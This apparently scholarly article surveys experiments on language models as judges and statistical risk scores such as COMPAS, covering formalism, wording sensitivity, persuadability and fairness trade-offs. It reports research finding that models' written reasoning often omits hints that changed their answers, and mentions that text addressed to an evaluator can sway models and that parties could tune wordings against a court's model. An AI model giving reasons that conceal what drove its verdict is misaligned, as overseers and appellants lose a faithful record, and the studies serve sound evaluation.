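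Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and the two scholars edited, describes some of the attempts. They asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

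Posner and Saran think this makes GPT-4o the worse judge. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided in nearly the same way as students, and few people believe that students judge better than professionals. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, wrote that this last argument "cracked us up".

It is also a weak argument. Students and GPT-4o share one trait in one case, and the students' inexperience does not show that the trait is a fault. Judges may have learned from experience when mercy is right, or they may have picked up a bad habit. In terms of Chen and Sigstad's model, a defendant's likeability is close to a fixed characteristic, so letting it influence verdicts weakens people's reason to obey the law. The judges' results are also less certain than GPT-4o's. There were only 31 judges across four versions,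 or about eight per version, so one judge deciding differently would change a version's result by roughly 12 percentage points.

### A car accident and two states' laws

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a problem that the law does settle. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the same problem, a realistic but fictitious car accident case. In the case, a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. The choice affected how much the injured person would receive, because only one of the two states capped damages.

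Wyoming follows an old rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a more flexible standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. When both parties come from the same state, that is usually their home state.

| Court sits in | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
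|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The materials also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, which gave eight versions. Posner and Saran gave these versions to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and counted any departure from the governing law as an error. By that measure, GPT-5 was correct 100% of the time and the judges 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also made no errors.

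The judges were probably not guessing, although random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. Someone who always chose the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming cell and wrong in every South Dakota cell, and someone who always chose the law without a cap would also be right in exactly half of the cells. The human study contains signs of both habits. Spamann and Klerman report that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule, and Klerman and Spamann write in their 2021 draft that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

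These habits matter for the dispute over formalism, the strict application of legal rules regardless of sympathy or fairness. Posner and Saran concede that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard allows, and they leave open whether models that never depart from the law are becoming better or worse than judges. But judges who apply an old rule where the law calls for a flexible standard are not using that discretion. They also were not showing mercy to the more appealing party, since Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy. The preference for full compensation is easier to defend, as a sense that an injured person should be made whole. Still, a legislature had chosen to cap compensation, and drivers and insurers cannot plan around a cap that judges apply only when they agree with it.

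Posner remains unconvinced. In an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked whether the audience would want law students as judges, and said of very close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His objection is again about authority, and a perfect score does not resolve it.

The perfect score is also limited evidence because GPT-5 solved several versions of one problem, not a range of different problems. Klerman and Spamann published their study before GPT-5 came out, so it may have been in the model's training data. In real cases, judges can spend more than 50 minutes on such a question and usually have clerks to research it.

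### How rigid the models are

A model might produce formalist decisions only because it was told to act as a judge. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with GPT-4o and two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments totaling about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide according to justice. Humans weighed both under either instruction.

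The models' formalism therefore depends heavily on their instructions, so whoever writes a court's instructions would be choosing between two kinds of judge. Behavior between the two was harder to obtain. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they stayed far more rigid than the humans.

Formalism also doesn't protect a model against every irrelevant influence. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models had a higher threshold for conviction than human jurors and were more consistent, but they showed similar psychological biases. The biases may have reappeared because a juror deciding whether to believe an accusation has no precedent to follow.

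Consistency can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the study used the judges' average as its benchmark, and every model came closer to it than the judges did. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

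An example shows why the conclusion goes too far. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always imposes 10 years differs from it by only 2, so it is closer to the average than the judges typically are, even though it is always two years harsher. If the right sentence were 5 years, the model's sentence would be 5 years too long. The study gives good evidence that models would reduce the disparity between offenders sentenced by different judges, but it can't show whether the common sentence would be fair.

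### Exams and reasonable behaviour

Legal skill involves more than applying a given rule. In 2025 Poland's Public Procurement Office wanted to know how far language models could help the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three recent models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, on the Chamber's qualifying exam. The exam begins with 50 multiple-choice questions, after which candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a case study.

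The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. They cited legal provisions wrongly, invented material and argued weakly. Karp and colleagues had tuned their system on five past exams, where the scores looked good. They also had language models grade the answers, and those grades often differed from the examining committee's. A court that relied on one model to certify another could therefore buy a system that human examiners would fail. The failures are dated, since developers have released much stronger models since then.

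Many legal questions, such as whether a landlord gave reasonable notice or a shop cleaned up a spill in a reasonable time, have no answer in any statute. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 such questions to 26 models from six American and Chinese developers, asking each model every question 20 times. The questions included how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. About half of 500 people answered the same questions, while the others gave the ideal amount instead of the reasonable one.

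The models' answers generally tracked the human ones but varied less, and a model occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed number. The models' answers also tended to favour the government and companies, and were closest to those of people who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these last results suggestive and say they need more research. The questions gave almost no context and the models were instructed not to explain their answers, so a model with a full case file might answer differently.

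The lack of variety would matter most on a jury, because twelve copies of a model mostly produce the same answer and so would lose much of the argument that twelve people must have when they disagree about, for example, how long a traffic stop should last.

Researchers have mostly given the newest models general tests rather than legal ones. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested whether models could pick the correct one of two answers to difficult questions. GPT-5.6 was right 84% of the time when it answered immediately and 93% when it could reason first, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95%. These scores suggest that the Polish results understate what current models can do, but picking the correct one of two answers is much easier than writing a judgment.

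### Verdicts that change with the wording

A judge should reach the same verdict whether a question reads "is the driver covered?" or "does the policy cover the driver?" In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi took five legal questions from earlier work and had each rephrased 2,000 times. The models' answers were highly sensitive to phrasing, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used questions from appeals that had divided human judges. They found that leading models could give different answers to the same question even when the wording was unchanged.

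Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, used more cases and fewer wordings. They took 138 insurance disputes and asked 15 older models, including GPT-4 from 2023, whether the policy covered the loss. They worded each question in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the person was *not* covered, and others swapped the order of two options. These small changes could produce very different conclusions. At best, the models' answers correlated moderately with those of 1,338 people who had judged the same disputes.

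Purushothama and colleagues warn that an interested party could exploit the weakness. Suppose a model would find for the weaker side under only one wording in ten, and a lawyer tries 20 wordings whose results are independent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The lawyer then shows the court only a wording that worked. A court could guard against this by fixing the wording before anyone sees an answer, or by running hundreds of paraphrases and looking at the whole distribution of answers.

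Part of the instability may come from how researchers score the models. Purushothama and colleagues measured the probability that the model's first word would be "yes" or "no", which they found more robust than reading the full answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity reported in general tests comes from rigid scoring methods rather than a flaw in the models. Scoring probably explains some of the variation but not all of it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, found that all 14 models they used as evaluators responded to framing. Some model families tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, while others tended to reject it. In Subramanian's tests, swapping the order of the two answers changed 8–13% of the verdicts of even the strongest fast decision models, which return a probability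 without writing any text.

The main reply on legal texts comes from Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose earlier article had supplied Choi's five questions. Critics had objected that no experiment could show whether a model interprets a text correctly, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein pressed this objection hardest in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). To get around it, Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a clause that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked readers to predict what the clause said.

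Laypeople chose correctly about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were correct 59% of the time and the models 88%. Differently trained models consistently gave the same answer under various prompts. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms of a contract, the predictions moved in the direction the new terms implied, so they depended on the contract's wording and not just on what such contracts usually say. The models also did well on more than 100 further contracts.

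This is the best evidence so far that wording need not decide the outcome, at least when a model has a long document to work from. But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the specific language of the contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. A company with an unusual contract would therefore face a much higher risk of error than the 88% implies, much as a member of an unusual group does when a program relies on the group's average. The parties had also agreed on every hidden clause, whereas the parties to a real dispute may never have written the missing clause because they could not agree on it.

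### One speed limit, 52 programmers

One way to try to avoid these problems is to write the law as ordinary computer code, which gives the same output for the same input every time. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tried this with one of the simplest laws, the speed limit. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers, who each worked alone on a program to detect violations and issue tickets.

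The same drive produced anywhere from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. A speed limit doesn't define how many offences a driver commits by staying above it for ten minutes. Police officers settle such questions without noticing, but programmers have to write down an answer. If a sensor takes one reading per second, a programmer who counts each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets for those ten minutes. Another who counts the whole stretch as one offence issues a single ticket, and a third who allows a few miles per hour of tolerance may issue none.

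One group of programmers received a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and their results varied less but still differed. So code moves discretion to whoever writes the specification, often someone with no legal training, and applies that person's choice to every driver. Anyone who can read the program can at least see the choice. Some of the 52 programs would also have been very useful to a city that depended on fines, and their programmers could all have said that they were enforcing the posted limit.

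### Model output as evidence of what the law means

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an American appeals court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots what the word ordinarily meant and suggested that other judges consider doing the same. In a later case, about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching anyone, Newsom asked three models several times what "physically restrained" meant. In the models' answers, the phrase consistently required tangible force. The method is appealing because models have learned from an enormous amount of everyday writing, so their answers might replace a judge's intuition with something like a survey.

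Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that the method would fail even if a model could accurately predict ordinary people's answers, because someone has to decide how much context to include in the question, and that choice often settles the answer. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), two Supreme Court justices who both claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of a 1964 ban on sex discrimination disagreed over whether it protected gay and transgender employees, because only one of them thought attitudes in 1964 were relevant to what the words meant. Surveying people or models could not have settled whether those attitudes were relevant. If all judges agreed to use one model and one prompt, they would become more consistent, but engineers at a technology company would make the remaining choices.

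Pruss and Allen also deny that ordinary meaning is a fact that can be measured. Judges who rely on it usually ask what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and deciding who is reasonable is a value judgment. Pruss and Allen criticise an experiment on the rule "no vehicles in the park", in which two scholars tried different prompts until ChatGPT's answers resembled those of a human survey. In their view, the scholars chose the outcome they regarded as correct and then designed the questions to reproduce it.

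Their last objection is political. Even a perfect poll would replace a court's judgment with the opinions and prejudices of whoever took part, but a defendant is entitled to a decision from someone with the authority to make it.

The objection about context is right, but it applies just as much to a judge who picks a convenient dictionary, and a recorded prompt is easier to challenge than an unrecorded intuition. Arbel and Hoffman's hidden clauses show that the objection about facts doesn't cover every legal text, since what two companies agreed in a contract is a fact. That objection is much stronger for statutes, which have no hidden clause to check against, so a model's opinion on what a statute means has no known error rate. The political objection seems too broad. People can obey a law only as they understand it, so how ordinary readers understand a criminal statute bears on whether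 they had fair warning. That would justify using a good survey to protect a defendant from a surprising reading, but not to secure a conviction.

### Whether written reasons show what moved the verdict

Judges write reasons partly so that a higher court can find mistakes, which works only if the reasons describe what actually led to the decision. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether language models' reasoning does this, though not on legal decisions, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1, another model from early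 2025, did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning explained the answer in a different way.

Legal experiments from 2026 support the same conclusion, though less directly. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, collected 24,000 verdicts from models acting as appeal judges and noticed that a verdict occasionally contradicted the reasoning written just before it. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons changed human decisions but had little effect on the models'. Requiring reasons is partly meant to make judges reconsider when they struggle to write a convincing argument, but it seems to have done little for the models in that study.

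Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score in Subramanian's tests by about nine percentage points. Working through a problem can improve an answer even if the written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. But an appeal court needs to know what was omitted. If the order of the briefs decided a close case and the judgment discusses only precedent, the losing side will find no grounds for appeal.

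Human judges also leave things out of their opinions, and Posner suggested in his lecture that models may have learned to do this from them. Models train on the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which does not always match how judges reached their decisions. But a court can check a model by rerunning the case with the briefs in the other order.

### Contested facts, witnesses and parties who adapt

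The vignettes, or short written cases, used in these experiments stated where the accident had happened and where the parties lived, so the judges and GPT-5 only had to apply the law. In many trials, the parties dispute what happened. For example, two drivers may each say that the other ran a red light, when a document is missing and the only independent witness saw part of the collision in a mirror. A score of 100% on the legal question does not measure how well a model would resolve such a dispute.

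A vignette also gives every adjudicator the same file, while a trial judge can ask a witness another question, order a party to produce its phone records, or notice that an answer avoided the point. Courtroom impressions can mislead judges, but a fixed text cannot test whether a model would ask the question that exposes a lie. These experiments also don't test how judges use a model's advice, which a study in Pakistan examined, or how people behave when a machine decides their real dispute, as the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator does.

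Lawyers adapt as well. Suttle and Lillis came closest to testing this. They took 15 appeals that had divided human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had four language models of varying ability write arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups of other models, or of the same ones, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. Since every advocate argued both sides of every case, an advocate's skill should have made no difference to a judge who looked only at the merits. Suttle and Lillis measured how much it did matter as

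|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates in n contests. If one wins 75 of 100, the result is 50/200, or 0.25, which is how far the winner's success rate exceeds 50%.

Averaged over all the pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to over 90%. The large commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 from late 2025, were generally harder to sway than DeepSeek's. Giving the advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case changed the averages only slightly for most judges. This suggests the better advocates owed their success more to presenting points well than to finding points the others had missed.

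Better lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too, and a judge whom no argument could persuade would be a bad one. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that picked winners at random would seem impossible to persuade. A lawyer gets one chance to argue a case before a human judge, but anyone with access to the court's model could test thousands of drafts on it and file the most successful. A richer party could afford to test more drafts. The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment did not test any on the judge beforehand. Subramanian found that text addressing the evaluator directly can also sway some models.

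## Statistical tests of risk scores for bail and sentencing

Most experiments with language models as judges don't affect real defendants. Risk scores have a longer record in real cases, and researchers can compare many thousands of predictions with whether the people judges released later came back to court.

### How developers build and check a score

To build a score, a developer takes the records of people whom courts released and looks for facts that distinguish those who had a new arrest or missed a court date from the rest. A common method, logistic regression, gives each fact an odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of a new arrest are for people with that fact on their record, other things being equal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's weights seem to come from odds ratios rounded to the nearest whole number. For instance, an earlier missed court date with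 an odds ratio of 2.3 would add two points. *Psychological AI* presents rounding as a way to improve predictions. Very precise weights partly reflect accidents in the old records, so they may fit new defendants no better than rounded ones.

COMPAS is harder to describe because its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret. It uses more than 130 variables, according to *Psychological AI*, but attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest that it too is roughly a weighted sum. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

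Few of these tools use modern machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one such system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, and mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. Machine learning does best with images, sound or long texts, whereas a risk score uses a short list of facts such as age and previous convictions.

To validate a score, researchers apply it to people whose records the developer did not use to build it, follow them for a year or more, and check whether those with higher scores had more arrests. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies of common sentencing tools and found that the tools typically appeared to perform better in small studies and in those with a tool's developer among the authors. Of the 11 tools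 included in the search, two had no eligible validation study, and only the developers had validated two others.

### What an AUC of 0.7 means for one defendant

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 across the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people. They rated 14 of these studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because of how the researchers had analysed the data.

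A tool with an AUC of 0.7 has a 70% chance of ranking someone who will be arrested again above someone who won't. A judge decides about one defendant at a time, so calibration matters more than ranking. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for sex offenders. In one, the tool predicted 90% more reoffenders than there were. In the other, it predicted 30% more, although that study was too imprecise to rule out good calibration. Most of the studies also did not report false positive rates, the error rate that a judge applying the Daubert test would ask about.

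COMPAS is an exception because journalists published the data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received scores in 2013 and 2014. Of the 7,214 people in its main comparison, 45% were arrested again within two years. The rate was 61% for people with medium or high scores and 31% for people with low scores. A medium or high score had a likelihood ratio of 1.94, so it was about as informative as a match on a blood type that half the possible suspects share.

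Even these percentages are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the data, and put the true rate of new arrests at 36.2%. The mistake barely affected the error rates, so we can apply the same likelihood ratios to the corrected figure. A medium or high score then implies about a 52% probability of a new arrest, and a low score about 24%. These estimates are useful to a county deciding how many people it can safely release, but an individual defendant with a medium or high score is about as likely to be rearrested as not.

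### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. In the table, a flag means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
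| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. When it counted only high scores, they were three times as likely.

Northpointe replied that the right test was the last row, which shows that about six in ten flagged people had a new arrest, whatever their race. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also well calibrated by race, so a score of 7, for example, implied about the same risk for a Black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica answered that Northpointe had taken the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to a defendant whom the tool wrongly classifies as a future criminal.

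The two sides were using the same table to answer different questions. One was how likely a flagged person is to be arrested again, which a judge needs to know. The other was how likely the tool is to flag someone who will not be arrested again, which matters to defendants in that position.

### Why both sides had correct figures

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these quantities depend on one another:

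FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate of new arrests, PPV (the positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who will be arrested again, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

Two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35, illustrate the formula. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will have a new arrest, and the tool flags 325 of them. Those 325 make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the other 40%, about 217 people, are false positives. The false positive rate is therefore 217 out of the 500 people who will have no new arrest, or 43%. In the second group, the base rate is 40%. The tool flags 260 of the 400 people who will have a new arrest and about 173 of the 600 who will not, for a false positive rate of 29%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses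 the same share of people who will have a new arrest, but the false positive rates differ by 14 percentage points.

In Broward County, if Black defendants had kept their own base rate but had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as white defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 38% instead of 45%. The difference in rearrest rates alone would therefore have produced most of the gap in false positive rates between the two groups. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who were arrested again, which raised their false positive rate further.

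A more general result appeared at about the same time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that are stated as probabilities and asked for three things at once: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who will have a new arrest (x), and the same average score in both groups for people who won't (y). Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

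p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs whenever their base rates differ. A tool therefore can't meet all three conditions when base rates differ unless it predicts perfectly, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can't come close to meeting all three unless its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including when a panel of human judges estimates risk.

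Unequal false positive rates can therefore do harm even though, given the theorem, they don't prove that Northpointe built racial prejudice into COMPAS. If a court added 12 months to the sentence of every flagged defendant, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve an average of 2.6 months longer than white defendants who would not be rearrested. Long criminal records don't fully explain the gap in false positive rates, because Chouldechova also found it among people with few previous offences. After adjustment for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of being flagged were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants who were not rearrested as for white defendants who were not rearrested.

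If a county made the false positive rates equal while keeping the PPV the same for both groups, the tool would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, compared with 28% before. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to give up equal PPVs, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. Two defendants with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, which many courts would probably not allow.

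These calculations all assume the recorded base rates are accurate, which is the weakest part of Northpointe's defence, because arrests are only a proxy for crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Black defendants may have reoffended more often, but the same rates would appear if 60% of each group had reoffended and police had caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. In that case COMPAS, though calibrated for arrests, would be badly miscalibrated for crime.

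COMPAS also showed a disparity by sex. Among defendants it rated high risk, 47.5% of women were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. By Northpointe's own standard, the tool was unfair to women. The company sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### A program against New York's judges

A mediocre risk score can still predict better than a judge deciding alone. In the best-known test of this, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used bail decisions from New York City. They trained a machine-learning program on defendants' records and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. They estimated that the program could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase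 in crime. They also estimated that racial disparities would have fallen.

The judges erred mainly with high-risk defendants, releasing those with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treating low-risk people as risky if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants.

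Risk scores for bail are hard to test because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have records that look the same. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss court, and jails the other 40. If none of those 40 would have missed court, the rate for the whole group is 12%, and if all of them would have, it is 52%. A program that applied the released defendants' rate to the whole group would estimate 20%. That estimate could be wrong, because the judge may have jailed the 40 for something the records don't contain, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

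New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that a lenient judge receives 100 such defendants and releases 90, of whom 24 miss court. If all 100 had been released, between 24 and 34 would have missed court. Since 12 of the strict judge's released defendants missed court, between 12 and 22 of the 40 in jail would have done so, or 30% to 55%. The program's 20% was therefore too low, and the strict judge had noticed some risk that the program missed. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency in this way, and tried a range of assumptions for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The estimate of 24.7% is better supported than the 41.9%, because a program that reduces the jail population has to release many people whose behaviour after release nobody has observed.

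Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates. A judge who releases a risky single parent may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that the children matter more. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, allowed for this by testing whether any combination of preferences and private information could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. For example, a judge who applies the same priorities to everyone of the same race and age should jail those above some level of risk and release those below it. No single cut-off could explain the judge's decisions if, say, the people released from the riskiest tenth of that group missed court 40% of the time, while those jailed from the safest tenth would have missed it at most 25% of the time. The judge must then have misjudged the risk.

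Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had heard 243,118 in total. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes, mainly by reacting too little to differences in risk. A statistical rule did at least as well as the judges who made these mistakes, under a range of views about how bad jail is compared with a missed court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the result was less clear when the rule replaced every judge.

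This finding is more modest and more believable than the 2018 headline figures, but it still depends on an assumption about which facts may affect a judge's preferences. If preferences could depend on everything in the file, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with some set of preferences. The data also end in 2013, and New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019.

Neither study tested a tool that courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a comparison by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) in which the PSA's recommendations produced more false positives than judges deciding alone, and following them would have meant imposing cash bail more often than necessary. The success of a custom-built program in New York is therefore weak evidence about whether a county should buy a particular score.

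### Untrained people, magistrates and prosecutors

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people recruited online who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. The participants did about as well as COMPAS, even though COMPAS has more than 130 variables.

Critics have since pointed out that participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, so they could work out how common reoffending was and adjust their predictions. Judges rarely get such feedback, and people predicted considerably worse in later studies that withheld it. The descriptions also contained only relevant facts, neatly arranged, whereas a judge has to pick them out of police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' speeches. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that judges predict as well as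 COMPAS. It more strongly supports the conclusion that the extra variables add little to COMPAS's accuracy, because participants matched it using a few facts about each defendant.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or to demand money. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of the magistrate's decisions.

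Before fitting those trees, however, Manchanda and colleagues removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree could predict. They read 100 of these cases and found errors on forms, offences recorded in other counties, and details that had come out at the hearing, such as how violent an assault was. Leaving out cases with errors on forms is reasonable, but a magistrate who considers how violent an assault was is exercising the individual judgment that defenders of human judges value. Removing those cases makes the magistrates look more mechanical than they were.

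The magistrates' formulas also differed. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision in both about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of cases, and two people granting bonds at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Agreement of 55% therefore suggests that some magistrates were far more generous than others, and the 76% figure shows less consistency than it seems to. Matched cases are never identical, and their differences would also lower both figures.

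A magistrate's decisions can be consistent but wrong. In *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime*, Harrington, Murdock and Shaffer (2026) asked prosecutors how rates of rearrest for violence vary with age and criminal history. The prosecutors underestimated how much the rate falls with age and overestimated how much it rises with a longer record. The researchers then linked the answers to the prosecutors' own cases, which the prosecutors had received more or less at random. Prosecutors' beliefs predicted whom they helped to imprison, and defendants whose prosecutors had more accurate beliefs were both imprisoned less and rearrested for violence less often.

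This is probably the best argument for some kind of statistical aid. The prosecutors were wrong about two averages that anyone with the records can calculate, so correcting them would not require a secret formula. A one-page table of rearrest rates by age and criminal history might correct much of their error.

### What a sentence depends on besides rearrest

These audits test how well a score predicts a new arrest or a missed court date. That is close to what the law requires a judge to decide at a bail hearing, especially when the question is whether the defendant will return to court. A sentencing judge also has to decide what punishment the offender deserves and what is proportionate to the crime, and a higher AUC doesn't help with either decision.

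A defendant's risk of reoffending can be a poor guide to the sentence they deserve, as the treatment of age shows. In ProPublica's analysis, age was the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score, and defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get one as middle-aged defendants with similar records. Courts often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people have less self-control and more time to change. If a 19-year-old and a 50-year-old commit the same burglary together, a judge who followed the score would give the 19-year-old the longer sentence, even though the 19-year-old is usually considered less to blame. Similarly, someone who kills a relative in a lifelong quarrel may be very unlikely to offend again, and a habitual shoplifter almost certain to, but few people think the shoplifter should serve longer.

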